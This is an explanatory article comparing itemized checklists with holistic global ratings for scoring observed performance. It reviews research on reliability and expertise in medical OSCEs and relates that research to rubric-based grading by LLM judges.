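# Itemized checklists versus holistic global ratings in assessing performance, from clinical examinations to AI grading

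## What are checklists and global ratings, and how does each score a performance?

Checklists and global ratings are two ways to score an observed performance. With a checklist, an examiner marks each specific action on a list as done or not done, and usually adds up the marks. With a global rating, the examiner judges the whole performance, or a few broad aspects of it, on a short scale such as one to five. Medical educators have compared the two since the 1970s, when the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) brought checklists into the testing of doctors. Developers of AI systems now face the same choice when they use large language models to grade other models' answers. The grader can work through a list of criteria or give one overall score.

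In *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*, Sherbino divides the medical side of the debate into "lumpers", who think a complex performance loses its meaning when examiners break it up, and "splitters", who expect finer detail to reveal the elements of a complex ability. Sherbino also thinks the contrast is exaggerated, and the forms examiners use do blend the two approaches a good deal.

### The OSCE and its origin

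A medical student in the early 1970s typically faced two examiners and a few patients. Gleeson (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, describes a clinical examination with one long case and several short ones, which mostly tested physical examination, with little attention to how the student took a history. Students in the same year might see quite different patients, so results depended a lot on luck. Examiners also differed in severity, and medical schools still call the harsh ones hawks and the lenient ones doves.

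Ronald Harden and colleagues in Glasgow and Dundee published an alternative in 1975. Students moved round a circuit of stations in a hospital ward and spent five minutes at each. A circuit of sixteen took 85 minutes. A student might listen to a patient's heart at one station, then answer multiple-choice questions about the findings at the next, with no chance to go back and repair an omission. At some stations an examiner watched and ticked off actions on a list that the panel had agreed beforehand, such as feeling the pulse in both limbs, counting the rate with a watch and sitting the patient up to listen.

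Harden's group later revised this yes/no form so that the examiner could record that a student had carried out a step unsatisfactorily, and could grade the student's general proficiency on a five-point scale at the foot of the checklist. The 1975 design therefore already included a global rating.

The format got its name later. Gleeson, who worked with Harden in Dundee and so has a stake in who gets credit, dates the full title to a 1977 dissertation and its first appearance in print to 1979. By this account, Gleeson insisted on the word "objective" to get away from the "luck of the draw". In June 1977 the Dundee surgeons used the format for their final examination, testing more than 100 students at 20 stations in one morning. One examiner told Gleeson that working with the checklists was "intellectual boredom".

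The designers of the OSCE expected checklists to make examiners more consistent, and many stations to sample more of what a doctor has to do. Newble (2004), in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence*, compares the OSCE with the multiple-choice test, which had already replaced the essay because markers of essays disagreed and each essay covered so little ground. Newble also points out that an OSCE is a framework for organising an examination and does not require a particular scoring method, so an examiner at a station can use a checklist, a global scale or both.

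The framework has changed little. In the examination that the Medical Council of Canada (MCC) runs for doctors who trained abroad, each candidate completes ten stations that count and two pilot stations, at eleven minutes each, according to MCC's *NAC Examination Annual Technical Report 2025* (2025). At each station, the candidate meets a standardized patient, a person trained to portray a patient the same way for every candidate, while one examiner watches and scores.

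### What the forms look like

The marksheet in St Emlyns' *Chest Pain*, a practice station from a teaching site for emergency medicine, is almost entirely a checklist. It has 25 items worth one mark each, and the pass mark is 15. The candidate earns one mark each for asking about known allergies, asking what makes the pain better or worse, and checking vital signs. Discussing the possible diagnoses also earns only one mark. A candidate could lose all four marks for investigations and management and still pass with 21. In a few notes below the marks, the examiner is asked to evaluate the "logical flow" of the history and how well the student arrives at a diagnosis and a plan, but these notes carry no points.

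Checklist items can be scored on a scale instead of yes/no. Khan, Gaunt and colleagues (2013), in *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, a guide for medical schools, compare two ways of scoring a chest examination. In the binary version, the examiner ticks off steps such as inspection, palpation and percussion. In the other, the examiner grades the chest examination from 1 (an unstructured approach) to 5 (a structured approach that completes every key step). Khan and colleagues still count the second version as a kind of checklist because it covers one element of the consultation, and they reserve "global rating" for a judgement of the whole station. Other writers define the terms differently, which is one reason studies of "checklists" are hard to compare.

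Rating a few broad domains lies between the long list and the single grade. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, uses this form in PLAB 2, its clinical test for doctors who qualified abroad. The GMC's *How will you be tested?* lists three domains:

- data gathering, technical and assessment skills (history, physical examination, procedures, investigations)
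- clinical management skills (reaching a diagnosis, explaining it, making a plan)
- interpersonal skills (rapport, open and closed questions, involving the patient, professionalism)

Exam designers choose how many domains to use. RCEMLearning's *Domain Based Marking*, from the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, has seven, including teaching skills and prioritisation. To help examiners mark consistently, the GMC now supplies anchor statements, short descriptions of performance at a given mark, for every other point on the scale. Cope and Cullen (2025) report this change in *PLAB External Examiner Report 2025* and add that the GMC has removed checklist-style marking from how it develops stations.

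PLAB 2 also uses a single global rating. The examiner judges each performance Unsatisfactory, Borderline, Satisfactory or Good, as the GMC's *Understanding your results* explains. Candidates never see this grade, and it adds nothing to their marks. Analysts use it to set the pass mark. They plot the candidates' station marks against the examiners' overall grades, fit a straight line, and read off the mark that corresponds to "Borderline". MCC set its pass score by the same method, so in both countries examiners' overall impressions determine how many points candidates need to pass.

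The Canadian examination mixes the forms within a station. Examiners there use short checklists of the critical steps, oral questions and five-point ratings, and the station score is simply

station score = (points earned ÷ points possible) × 100.

MCC's worked example has four items worth one point each and five worth four points each. The candidate earns 3 of the 4 points on the smaller items and 12 of the 20 on the larger ones, so the score is 15 ÷ 24 × 100 = 62.5. The five larger items carry five sixths of the total because each item's maximum points set its weight, even though no weights are stated.

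### Two candidates at one station

In a hypothetical examination station, the patient is a 60-year-old man with chest pain. If asked, he says that the pain came on suddenly, felt like tearing and went through to his back. This pattern suggests aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The examiner's checklist has twenty questions that a candidate should ask.

Candidate A asks all twenty questions, politely and in order, and concludes that the man is having a heart attack. Candidate B asks eight. After the man answers the question about his back, B asks narrower questions, identifies the dissection and calls for an urgent scan. The checklist scores below follow from this description, and the ratings are examples of what a reasonable examiner might give.

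| Form | Candidate A | Candidate B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checklist, twenty questions | 20/20 (100%) | 8/20 (40%) |
| Same checklist plus one mark for the diagnosis | 20/21 (95%) | 9/21 (43%) |
| Three domains, 0–4 each (data gathering, management, interpersonal) | 4 + 1 + 3 = 8/12 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10/12 |
| Single global rating, 1–5 | 2 | 4 |

With the pass mark at 60%, as on the St Emlyn's sheet, A passes on the checklist and B fails. On both kinds of rating, B ranks above A. Adding a mark for the diagnosis changes little, because it is only one of twenty-one. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* raises the general concern that a candidate can pick up many marks, miss something essential and still pass the station.

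The checklist isn't necessarily wrong. B never asked about allergies or current medicines, and may have guessed. Another examiner might give B a 3 or even a 2 for that, whereas any attentive examiner would count the same eight questions. If the station is meant to test whether second-year students can take a complete history, A did better. If it is meant to show who can safely see patients with chest pain, a form that puts A first is hard to defend, because A's patient might receive clot-dissolving drugs for a heart attack he is not having, and with a torn aorta those drugs could kill him.

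### Reliability, validity and the halo effect

Reliability is the consistency of scores, and Sherbino's summary of the research distinguishes three kinds. *Inter-rater reliability* is how closely two examiners agree when scoring the same performance, such as a recording of candidate B. *Inter-item reliability* is how closely scores on the items of one form correlate, for example whether candidates who get the mark for allergies also tend to get the mark for vital signs. *Inter-station reliability* is how consistently the stations of one examination rank the same candidates. If B scores higher than A on chest pain but lower on headache, asthma and a sore knee, the chest-pain result is weak evidence of who is the better doctor.

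Testing bodies often express the last two as Cronbach's alpha. MCC computes it across stations:

α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the station variances ÷ variance of the total score)

where n is the number of stations and variance measures how widely candidates' scores spread. Take two stations, each with a variance of 1. If they rank and space the candidates identically, the totals have a variance of 4, and α = 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1. If the stations have nothing to do with each other, the totals have a variance of only 2, and α = 2 × (1 − 2/2) = 0. To get inter-item reliability, put the items of one form in place of the stations. How the two formats compare on all three kinds is the subject of the next section.

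Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended ability. A score can be consistent without being valid. Two examiners using the chest-pain checklist would probably agree perfectly that A asked twenty questions and B asked eight, but their agreement wouldn't show that the number of questions measures anything worth knowing. Newble warns of "trivialization", in which checklist writers include what is easy to define and leave out things that are harder to define but matter as much or more. The resulting scores can still be very reliable.

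Ratings are prone to the halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression spreads into ratings of separate qualities. An examiner delighted by B's diagnosis may give B a 4 for rapport even though B was rather brusque. The halo effect also makes inter-item reliability misleading. If all three domain marks reflect a single impression, they will rise and fall together, and inter-item reliability will look excellent even though the examiner didn't judge the three qualities separately.

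### The same choice in AI grading

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade an answer, usually one that another model wrote. It may use a rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. In itemized grading, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. In holistic grading, the judge itself gives one overall score or picks the better of two answers, with or without a rubric. Developers use the results to compare models and, increasingly, as the reward in training.

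Chen and colleagues borrow three levels of rubric detail from educational assessment that correspond well to the clinical forms. A *holistic* rubric yields one overall judgement, like the single global rating. Their example is MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chatbots. An *analytic* rubric scores several dimensions separately, like the GMC's domains. An *atomic* rubric reduces each criterion to a yes/no proposition, so the judge decides only whether it is met, not to what degree. HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, is atomic. For this test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, roughly ten per conversation.

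The usual formula for turning such verdicts into a score is a weighted sum. Let criterion i have weight wᵢ and verdict vᵢ, where vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Then

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

This is MCC's station score with the weights written out. Some rubrics also give negative weights to harmful statements, and the denominator then normally includes only the positive weights, so that a perfect answer still scores 1. Suppose each of the twenty questions has a weight of 1 and the correct diagnosis has a weight of w. Candidate A scores 20/(20 + w) and candidate B scores (8 + w)/(20 + w), so B scores higher only if w is greater than 12, which means the diagnosis must count for more than twelve questions together. Someone has to decide that weight before the examination begins.

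### Three choices inside the word "checklist"

Choosing between a checklist and a global rating involves three decisions, which a human examiner at a station mostly has to make together.

Scoring methods differ in how finely they split quality, from one grade, through three domains, to twenty or more yes/no items. Khan and colleagues' five-point items are coarser than a yes/no checklist but finer than a single grade for the whole station.

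Checklist items can be judged together or separately. At an OSCE station, one examiner fills in the whole sheet, and by item fifteen has formed an opinion of the candidate that cannot be set aside. To get separate verdicts, a medical school would need twenty examiners with one item each. With an LLM judge, the only obstacle is cost, because a developer can send the same answer twenty times, each time with a single criterion and no record of the other verdicts. This stops one verdict from influencing the next, but a halo effect is still possible because the judge reads the entire answer each time, and a fluent answer could influence every verdict.

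Verdicts on individual criteria can be combined by a formula, which is explicit aggregation, or by a judge who weighs the whole rubric and returns one score, which is implicit aggregation. Clinical examinations use both. The GMC's *A sample OSCE station* lists what a candidate with a headache patient must demonstrate, from the duration of the pain to a diagnosis of possible migraine and a fluent consultation. The examiner uses judgement to turn this list, which looks like a checklist, into three domain marks. Explicit rules also differ. In a plain sum, points in one place make up for failure in another, and Newble prefers this for the examination as a whole because it is simple. The GMC requires PLAB 2 candidates to reach a total mark and also to pass a minimum number of stations.

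The developer of an AI grader can change any one of these while keeping the other two fixed, for example when grading a written transcript of candidate B's consultation. To vary only the splitting, the developer replaces the twenty criteria with three domains, but still calls the judge once for each and keeps the weighted sum. To vary only the separateness, the developer keeps the twenty criteria and the formula but puts all the criteria into a single prompt. To vary only the combining, the developer gives the judge its own twenty verdicts, asks for an overall mark, and compares that mark with the weighted sum of the same verdicts. Any difference between the two comes from the weighing, since the verdicts are identical.

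Comparisons of human examiners rarely separate these three choices. When an OSCE study sets a binary checklist against a single global rating, the global rater uses a coarser scale, judges everything at once and weighs it mentally, so any of the three could explain a difference in results. Writers on AI sometimes combine the choices too. The definition in Chen and colleagues requires criteria to be mutually independent units that a judge can verify independently, which ties fine splitting to separate judging. The choices aren't fully independent, because a grader that gives one undivided score has no items to separate and no verdicts to combine. The other two questions only arise once someone has split quality into parts.

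## Which format gives more reliable scores?

Global ratings tend to rank candidates more consistently from station to station than checklists do, while examiners agree with one another about equally well on either form. Supporters of checklists expected checklist scores to depend less on who is marking, because an item such as "asks about allergies" leaves an examiner little room for opinion.

In *Pitfalls in the pursuit of objectivity* (1991), Van der Vleuten, Norman and de Graaff distinguished between objectivity as a goal, meaning scores free of subjective influence, and objectivity as a set of strategies for reducing measurement error, such as replacing judgements with yes/no items. They called the use of these strategies "objectification". A medical school can adopt the strategies without reaching the goal. After reviewing studies that compared subjective with objectified methods, they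 concluded that the objectified ones weren't inherently more reliable.

This is partly because disagreement between examiners is only one source of error. Doctors also perform unevenly from one clinical problem to the next, so a score based on a few problems is unreliable however exactly the examiner records it. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, argue that the OSCE became reliable mainly because its short stations let a school sample many problems and examiners, and that standardisation contributed far less. In the figures they collected, the OSCE has a reliability of .54 after one hour of testing and .82 after four. A much less structured oral examination about patient cases has .50 and .82. Each figure comes from a single study and the designs differed, so the numbers only show that the two methods are in the same range.

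*A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) pooled 188 reliability estimates from 39 studies and found an average alpha of .66 across stations. Reliability was higher in examinations with more stations or more examiners at each station. An examination with too few stations will be unreliable with either format, so the practical question is whether one format gets more information from each station.

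### Ratings made with and without a checklist

Early evidence that global ratings could be reliable came from Ontario, where doctors who had trained abroad took an OSCE to enter a pre-internship programme. In *Validity and generalizability of global ratings in an objective structured clinical examination*, Cohen, Rothman and colleagues (1991) had expert examiners complete a detailed checklist for each candidate and give two five-point ratings, one for the approach to the patient's problem and one for attitude toward the patient. Both ratings had satisfactory reliability, which was stable across the 1989 and 1990 intakes.

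But these examiners also had a checklist to fill in, which may have made them watch more closely and so made their ratings more reliable. *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015) cites a 1996 experiment that avoided this problem. 96 medical students went through the same eight stations. Examiners scored 39 of them with detailed checklists and the other 57 with only a single global rating per station. Inter-rater and inter-station reliability were the same for both formats, so the global ratings matched the checklists even when examiners had no checklist to fill in.

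The most often cited evidence that global ratings are more reliable comes from surgery. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 general surgery residents, with one to six years of postgraduate training, on simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations. Two qualified surgeons marked at each station. One completed a checklist written for that operation and then a global rating scale, while the other completed only the global rating scale. Alpha across the stations was .79 for the checklists, .85 for the global ratings made without a checklist and .89 for those made after one.

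The checklists' alpha of .79 is best compared with the .85 for global ratings from surgeons who had no checklist to influence them. Regehr and colleagues concluded that having a checklist didn't improve the ratings' reliability, even though ratings made after completing one had an alpha of .89. With 53 residents, each alpha is uncertain by several hundredths, so the true gap between checklists and ratings alone could be smaller or larger than .06. The ratings also tracked the residents' level of training more closely than the checklists did.

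### How many stations each format needs

A gap of .06 sounds trivial. Its cost becomes clearer as testing time, and the Spearman-Brown formula makes the conversion. If an examination has reliability r and the organisers make it k times as long with stations of the same kind, then

new reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

To find the length needed for a target reliability R, rearrange this to

k = R(1 − r) ÷ (r(1 − R)).

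Licensing examinations commonly aim for a reliability of at least .90, according to *Reliability* (Downing, 2004). In Downing's example of lower reliability, a candidate who scores 575 on a test with a standard deviation of 100 and a reliability of .50 could plausibly get anything from 436 to 714 on a retest. With a reliability of .90, the same calculation gives a margin of about 62 points either way.

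For the surgical checklists, r is .79, so k = (.90 × .21) ÷ (.79 × .10) = 2.39. Multiplying the eight stations by 2.39 gives 19.1, which rounds up to 20 stations.

| Form | Alpha with 8 stations | Stations needed for .90 | Testing time at 15 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checklist | .79 | 20 | 5 hours |
| Global rating alone | .85 | 13 | 3 hours 15 minutes |
| Global rating after a checklist | .89 | 9 | 2 hours 15 minutes |

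On these figures, an examination board that switched from checklists to global ratings alone could drop seven stations, along with the surgeons and equipment they require. The saving depends on the added stations resembling the original eight, and on who sits the examination. First-year and sixth-year residents differ a lot in skill, which makes them easier to tell apart and raises reliability. If the variance in candidates' true ability were halved and the errors stayed the same, the number of stations needed would double, to 39 for checklists and 26 for global ratings alone. A class of final-year students may well be closer to that case.

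Read and colleagues had twelve examiners watch videos of the same twelve veterinary students at the same four stations, from haltering a cow to suturing skin. Because every examiner scored every student at every station, the researchers could estimate how much of the variation in scores came from the students, the examiners and the stations. With examiners who had marked OSCEs before, reliability was .76 for the checklists and .86 for the global ratings. With examiners who hadn't, it was .42 and .70. The researchers projected that, with one experienced examiner per station, the ratings would reach a reliability of .74 with five stations, while the checklists would reach .68 with twelve.

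The poor result for newcomers using checklists is surprising, since a list of steps is supposed to help them most. But all the examiners filled in the checklist before they rated, so the ratings may have benefited from a second look at the performance. The experienced examiners also differed more in severity when they rated, with differences between examiners accounting for 16% of the variance in their ratings and 4% in their checklist scores. The reliability coefficients leave out these differences because they measure only how consistently examiners rank the students. The differences matter when students meet different examiners, as in any OSCE with parallel circuits.

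### Pooled results from 45 studies

Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, collected every study up to early 2013 that they could find in which examiners used both forms on a simulated task. The 45 studies covered 1,819 trainees, with a median of only 27 per study. The pooled estimates, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

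| Kind of reliability | Global ratings | Checklists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inter-rater | .78 (.71–.83), 23 studies | .81 (.75–.85), 21 studies |
| Inter-item | .92 (.84–.95), 6 studies | .66 (0–.84), 4 studies |
| Inter-station | .80 (.73–.85), 10 studies | .69 (.56–.77), 10 studies |

The first row shows checklists doing better than earlier writers had led people to expect. Examiners agreed well on both forms, and if anything slightly better on checklists. This agreement also gives no support to the worry that global ratings are too subjective for two examiners to agree on. Global ratings did better in the other two rows, but the evidence there is thinner. The inter-item figure for checklists rests on four studies, and its interval starts at zero. For inter-station reliability, the most relevant kind for an examination board, the two intervals overlap.

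In this review, Ilgen and colleagues counted any form with more than two response options per item as a global rating. The average global form had six items, compared with 19 for the average checklist. Most of the evidence therefore concerns forms with several broad scales, which are closer to the GMC's three domains than to a single grade.

The review also covers a narrow range of tasks. Nearly all the studies tested technical skills such as surgery and endoscopy, and Sherbino notes that the review left out standardized patients. History-taking and explaining diagnoses, which make up much of a clinical OSCE, hardly appear. Ilgen and colleagues could not explain why an earlier review of OSCEs found lower inter-station reliability for global ratings than theirs did, when the two reviews' figures for checklists were similar. They also suspect that inter-rater reliability was high partly because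 many researchers deliberately recruited trainees at very different levels, which makes it easier for examiners to agree on who performed better.

A well-made checklist can be as reliable as a rating form. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating* describes a study of simulated emergencies in children in which both forms had inter-rater reliability above .9 and performed similarly. Its conclusion emphasizes careful form design and examiner training.

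### Correlations of .19 and .92

Checklist and global scores usually agree fairly well. Ilgen and colleagues found a correlation of .76 across the 16 studies they could pool, so either score accounts for about 58% of the variance in the other. The correlation varies widely between individual studies, and two of them show that it depends heavily on the study's design.

*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) reports a correlation at the low end, only .19, between checklist scores and overall marks in a Dutch emergency care course. The 144 residents each treated one simulated patient in front of one examiner. The checklist covered about ten critical decisions, such as recognising a blocked airway, and the examiner marked whether each was correct and whether it was timely. The same examiner also filled in a nine-item competency scale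 and gave the overall mark, which was out of ten.

Some of this gap comes from the choice of patients. Residents who drew the trauma patient averaged 40% on the checklist, while those who drew any of the other three averaged over 90%. The overall marks for the trauma patient were no lower than usual, so presumably either examiners allowed for the harder case or the trauma checklist was unreasonable. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives a correlation of about .35 among residents who treated the same patient, which is still low.

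To measure agreement, eight examiners then scored videos of 22 of the residents. Inter-rater reliability was .30 for whether decisions were correct, .39 for whether they were timely and .50 for the overall mark. Dankbaar and colleagues estimated that a reliability of .80 would take 13 examiners for correctness, five for timeliness and four for the overall mark. When asked about the checklist, examiners from different specialties disagreed over which items were relevant. Itemizing was supposed to remove differences of opinion, but a surgeon and an anaesthetist can watch the same resuscitation and still disagree about what counts as doing a step correctly.

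Dankbaar and colleagues' data don't support their general conclusion that more global scales should replace checklists. The live examiners had already given these 22 residents an average of 93% on the checklist, so there was little variation left to measure, and any form looks unreliable when nearly everyone does well on it. Harder items might have fixed this.

A final examination in Rwanda is at the other extreme, with students' overall checklist scores and global ratings correlating at .924. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) reports on 36 medical students who went through 15 stations. At each station, examiners completed a 20-mark checklist and then graded the student as failed, borderline or passed.

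This figure averages 15 stations per student, whereas the Dutch residents had one each, and averaging cancels a lot of noise. At single stations in Rwanda, the correlation ranged from .28 to .87, with a median of .59. Two further stations had no calculable correlation because every student passed. The same examiner also filled in both forms, one straight after the other. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced bias, although the software hid the checklist totals from examiners.

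They also argue that the ratings discriminated better, because examiners failed students six times at stations where no one fell below the checklist pass mark. Those were only six of 540 grades, and no independent evidence shows whether the students deserved to fail. The overall alpha of .76 doesn't show which form was more reliable either, because the paper doesn't report alpha separately for each. A high correlation of this kind shows that examiners who tick many boxes for a student also tend to pass that student, but it doesn't show which form is more reliable.

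### Where the extra consistency comes from

Global ratings' advantage in inter-item reliability is the easiest to discount, because the halo effect alone could produce it. Some examiners even give every item the same mark, which is known as straight-lining. Scores on checklist items are less likely to agree, because a single checklist may cover several kinds of skill. Downing adds that items at the same station are statistically dependent, so the reliability analysis of an OSCE with 20 stations and five items at each should use the 20 station scores, not the 100 item scores.

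In the Dutch data, the three communication items on the competency scale had a high internal consistency of .86, but inter-rater reliability on communication was only .27, the lowest of any part of the assessment. Each examiner rated a resident's communication consistently across the items, but the examiners disagreed with one another. Brannick and colleagues found a similar pattern across the OSCE literature. Interpersonal skills had higher reliability than clinical skills among the items within a station, but lower reliability across stations. A halo effect would produce this pattern, although people may also behave differently with different patients.

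Global ratings' higher inter-station reliability is harder to attribute to examiners carrying over an impression of the candidate, because a different examiner usually sits at each station. But in nearly all the multi-station studies that Ilgen and colleagues reviewed, examiners used the same rating form at every station, while the checklist changed with the task. A rating form with scales for efficiency and instrument handling measures roughly the same qualities whether the resident is closing a wound or joining two ends of bowel. The checklists for those operations test knowledge of different steps. Ilgen and colleagues suspect that this accounts for at least part of the checklists' lower reliability across stations. They got similar results when they analyzed only studies with three or more stations, but the checklists changed between stations in those studies too, so the reanalysis can't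 rule out this explanation.

The Swiss study *Abdominal ultrasound performance assessment* (Schneider, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of format. Two assessors scored each of 80 medical students at the same time, one using a detailed form and the other a generic one. Both forms covered the same five domains for a total of 30 points, but the detailed form had descriptions written for the particular scan, while the generic form had the same brief prompts at every station. Inter-item reliability averaged .70 on the detailed form and .80 on the generic one. The share of score variance due to students' performance was also higher on the generic form, at .53 against .47. To raise that share to .65, the detailed form would need 13 stations and the generic form ten.

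Both forms divided the performance equally finely, and neither was a checklist, so the level of detail can't explain the difference. Generic wording seems to raise consistency by itself. Some of the advantage that other studies credit to global judgement may therefore come from using one form throughout, and a school could get part of that advantage while still scoring each skill separately.

The higher alpha of global ratings could reflect better measurement of clinical skill or consistent measurement of something else. If examiners at every station rated only how confidently the candidate spoke, alpha would probably be high, but the scores would be a poor guide to who can recognise a torn aorta. A checklist could have a lower alpha because it accurately measures uneven knowledge. A student who knows a lot about hearts and little about knees should rank differently at those two stations.

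*Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a University of Ottawa doctoral dissertation, found signs of the second possibility in a medical licensing OSCE with 1,587 candidates. At two stations, one with a depressed patient and one with a delirious patient, one physician filled in a checklist while another used a rating scale written for the case. Both also rated how the candidate interacted with the patient. Internal consistency was .87 and .79 for the rating scales, compared with .55 and .64 for the checklists. But the rating-scale scores correlated most strongly with the ratings of patient interaction. Ratings meant to measure clinical skill may have depended a good deal on bedside manner, and the dissertation concludes that the more reliable scores may not have measured the intended part of clinical expertise.

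## Do checklists penalise experts?

Many medical educators believe that checklists penalise experts, and the belief rests mainly on one small experiment. In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (students on hospital placements), 14 residents in family practice and 14 practising family physicians. Each participant interviewed two standardized patients with psychiatric problems, for 15 minutes each. An examiner scored the content of each interview on a yes/no checklist and gave a global rating of how the participant conducted it. Participants gave one diagnosis two minutes into the interview and another at the end.

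The family physicians scored significantly higher than both other groups on the global ratings. On the checklists, despite their years of practice, they scored significantly lower than both groups, including the students.

The diagnoses are harder to interpret. All three groups became more accurate between the second minute and the fifteenth, and the groups didn't differ significantly from one another. The physicians were about as accurate as the others while covering fewer of the listed points, which suggests that some of those points contributed little to the diagnosis. But they were no more accurate, so apart from their years in practice, the only evidence that they interviewed best is the global rating, which is one of the two scores in dispute. With 14 people in each group and two cases apiece, the experiment could also have missed a real difference in accuracy.

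### Why an expert might skip questions

The usual explanation comes from research on how doctors reach a diagnosis. In the 1970s, researchers watched physicians and students interview standardized patients while thinking aloud. According to the review *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, physicians form one or a few hypotheses early in the encounter, then gather information to confirm or refute them. The researchers had hoped to find a method they could teach students, but students already used the same one, and the experts differed only in having better hypotheses. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* adds that stronger hypotheses make the testing more efficient, so an expert can stop sooner.

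Candidate B recognised the torn aorta after eight questions. Suppose that, on hearing about the tearing pain, B put the chance of a dissection at 50% and would order a scan for anything above 5%. B could still ask whether the man has had similar pain when climbing stairs, which would suggest heart disease. If a "yes" halved the odds of dissection from 1:1 to 1:2, the chance would fall to 33%, and B would order the scan anyway. Only an answer that cut the odds below 1:19 (5%) could change the decision. Candidate A, who never thought of a dissection, doesn't have this reason to skip the question and earns a checklist mark for asking it.

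This excuses skipping a question only if its answer can't affect what the doctor does next. Asking about allergies doesn't help B work out whether the aorta has torn, but the scan usually requires an injection of contrast dye, and some patients react badly to it, so an expert who skips that question should lose the mark.

Asking more questions also increases the chance of a misleading answer. *Assisting the Learning of Clinical Reasoning by Veterinary Medical Learners* describes beginners' data collection as "complete and mechanical" and recommends that they gradually let their hypotheses guide it, partly because complete collection produces more false positives. If each question had an independent 5% chance of producing a misleading answer, a doctor who asked twenty would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one, compared with 34% for a doctor who asked eight.

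Research on memory suggests that attention to detail may peak before expertise does. Advanced students can often recall more of a written case than experts can, which psychologists call the intermediate effect. *Expertise in clinical pathology* describes two changes that could explain this. Experts group many details under a few broader concepts, and they build up "illness scripts", stored patterns of how a disease usually presents. If interviewing works the same way, checklist scores could rise through medical school and residency and fall only later.

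Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues looked for these differences directly in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002). They went through videotapes of 14 clerks, 14 residents and 14 family physicians, evidently the same 42 people, and classified every utterance as a question, an empathic comment, a summary and so on. Questions made up 76% of what the clerks said and 67% of what the physicians said. All groups spoke more than once every ten seconds, or over 90 times in an interview. At 90 utterances each, a clerk would ask about 68 questions and a physician about 60.

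Sixty questions are enough to cover a checklist, so if the physicians lost marks, it was probably because they asked different questions, not because they stopped early. They also spent a third of their utterances on summaries, explanations and the like, which earn no credit on a list of questions. But only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between the groups, and Hodges and colleagues conceded that the signs of expertise were too subtle to count and classify. The hypothesis-testing account is plausible, but this study of interviews found only weak support for it.

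### Scores that rise with training

Two other studies often appear alongside the 1999 experiment, but neither shows that experts lose marks on checklists. *Analytic global OSCE ratings are sensitive to level of training* (Hodges and McIlroy, 2003) compared third- and fourth-year clerks at ten stations. Examiners rated empathy, coherence, and verbal and non-verbal expression. The fourth-year clerks got higher ratings overall, with clear differences in coherence and verbal expression but not in empathy or non-verbal expression. It counts in favour of ratings that they can apparently reflect a single extra year of training, but a comparison of students one year apart can't show how experienced doctors score on checklists.

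In the other study, the surgical one, Regehr and colleagues also used the scores to predict each resident's level of training. The checklists alone accounted for about 58% of the variance in training level (R² = .584). Adding the global rating from the surgeon who had completed the checklist raised R² to .711. The two sets of global ratings together, one from each surgeon at the station, gave an R² of .725, which wasn't significantly better than either set alone.

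The ratings therefore captured information about seniority that the checklists missed, explaining nearly a third of the variance the checklists had left unexplained. But an R² of .584 corresponds to a correlation of about .76, so senior residents did much better than junior ones on the checklists too. In this study, scores on both instruments rose with seniority, but the checklists were less sensitive to it.

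Checklist scores can keep rising past residency. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound, the median checklist score was 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants, and all the differences were significant. Checklist score and level of expertise had a correlation of .74, although one consultant scored only 109, just below the intern median.

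### Experienced physicians who omitted steps

In *Comparison of Two Simulated Procedural Assessment Formats in Attending Emergency Physicians*, Hock, Shah and colleagues (2021) tested 17 fully trained emergency physicians on lumbar puncture and on inserting a central line, a catheter that goes into a large vein in the neck. Each physician performed both procedures on a model and also described both aloud. Two raters completed a checklist, with 29 items for the central line and 21 for the lumbar puncture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the physician could do the procedure proficiently.

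| Procedure and format | Checklist items completed | Mean global rating (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central line, on a model | 78% | 4.8 |
| Central line, described aloud | 68% | 4.5 |
| Lumbar puncture, on a model | 86% | 4.9 |
| Lumbar puncture, described aloud | 74% | 4.8 |

An expert panel had earlier set the passing standard at no more than three missed items. On the models, one of 17 physicians met this standard for the central line, and six met it for the lumbar puncture. The raters were still confident in nearly all of the physicians. For the central line, physicians with up to five years in practice scored about 13 percentage points higher on the checklist than those with more than ten. Lumbar puncture scores did not differ significantly by experience.

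This looks like the 1999 pattern, but the hypothesis-testing explanation doesn't fit. Inserting a catheter doesn't involve narrowing down a diagnosis, so a skipped step is either unnecessary or a mistake. Hock and colleagues consider both possibilities. Some items, such as priming the tubing before placing the line, may have little to do with safety. But the physicians had inserted a median of only 2.5 central lines in the past year, and skills fade without practice. Some of the older physicians also had to learn ultrasound guidance, a newer technique, after their training.

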